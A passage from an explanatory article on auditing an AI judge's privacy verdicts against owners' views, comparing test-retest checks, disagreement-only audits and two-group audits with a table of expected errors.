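Owners also change their minds, so the evaluator can ask them some questions twice, a few weeks apart. If 90% of the answers match, and the errors are random and independent, about 5% of single answers don't reflect the owner's settled view. This check would miss a stable misunderstanding, because the owner would give the same answer both times.

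An AI judge that predicts verdicts from privacy statements can't replace the owners. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that human preferences are noisy, so even a highly accurate judge can't perfectly reproduce individual verdicts, and evaluators need to keep sampling people.

### Is it cheaper to check only disagreements?

An evaluator could get a narrower margin of error by checking only disagreements and assuming that all agreed decisions are right, but the estimate would be too high if some of them were wrong. With 400 random checks of disagreements, the margin would be 1.4 points, half that of the two-group audit. If *c* is 95%, though, the estimate would center on 87% when true quality is 83.4%, so the interval would usually exclude the true value.

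The table compares the typical total error of the two approaches, combining bias and chance. It assumes random samples, accurate auditors, and the same *a* and *d* as before.

| Number of checks | Disagreements only, *c* = 95% | Both groups, *c* = 95% | Disagreements only, *c* = 99% | Both groups, *c* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 points | 3.0 points | 1.6 points | 2.1 points |
| 400 | 3.6 points | 1.5 points | 1.0 points | 1.1 points |
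| 1,600 | 3.6 points | 0.7 points | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |

If *c* is 95%, the two-group audit is more accurate than checking only disagreements from about 55 checks, and 71 checks divided between the groups are as good as an unlimited number of checks on disagreements. If *c* is 99%, checking only disagreements is slightly better up to about 500 checks. The evaluator can't tell which case applies without checking some agreed decisions.

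An evaluator who already has reviews of disagreements may need to do only half an audit. If those reviews came from a random sample and used the same standard as the audit, 200 of them can serve as the disagreed half, and the evaluator only has to check another 200 agreed decisions.
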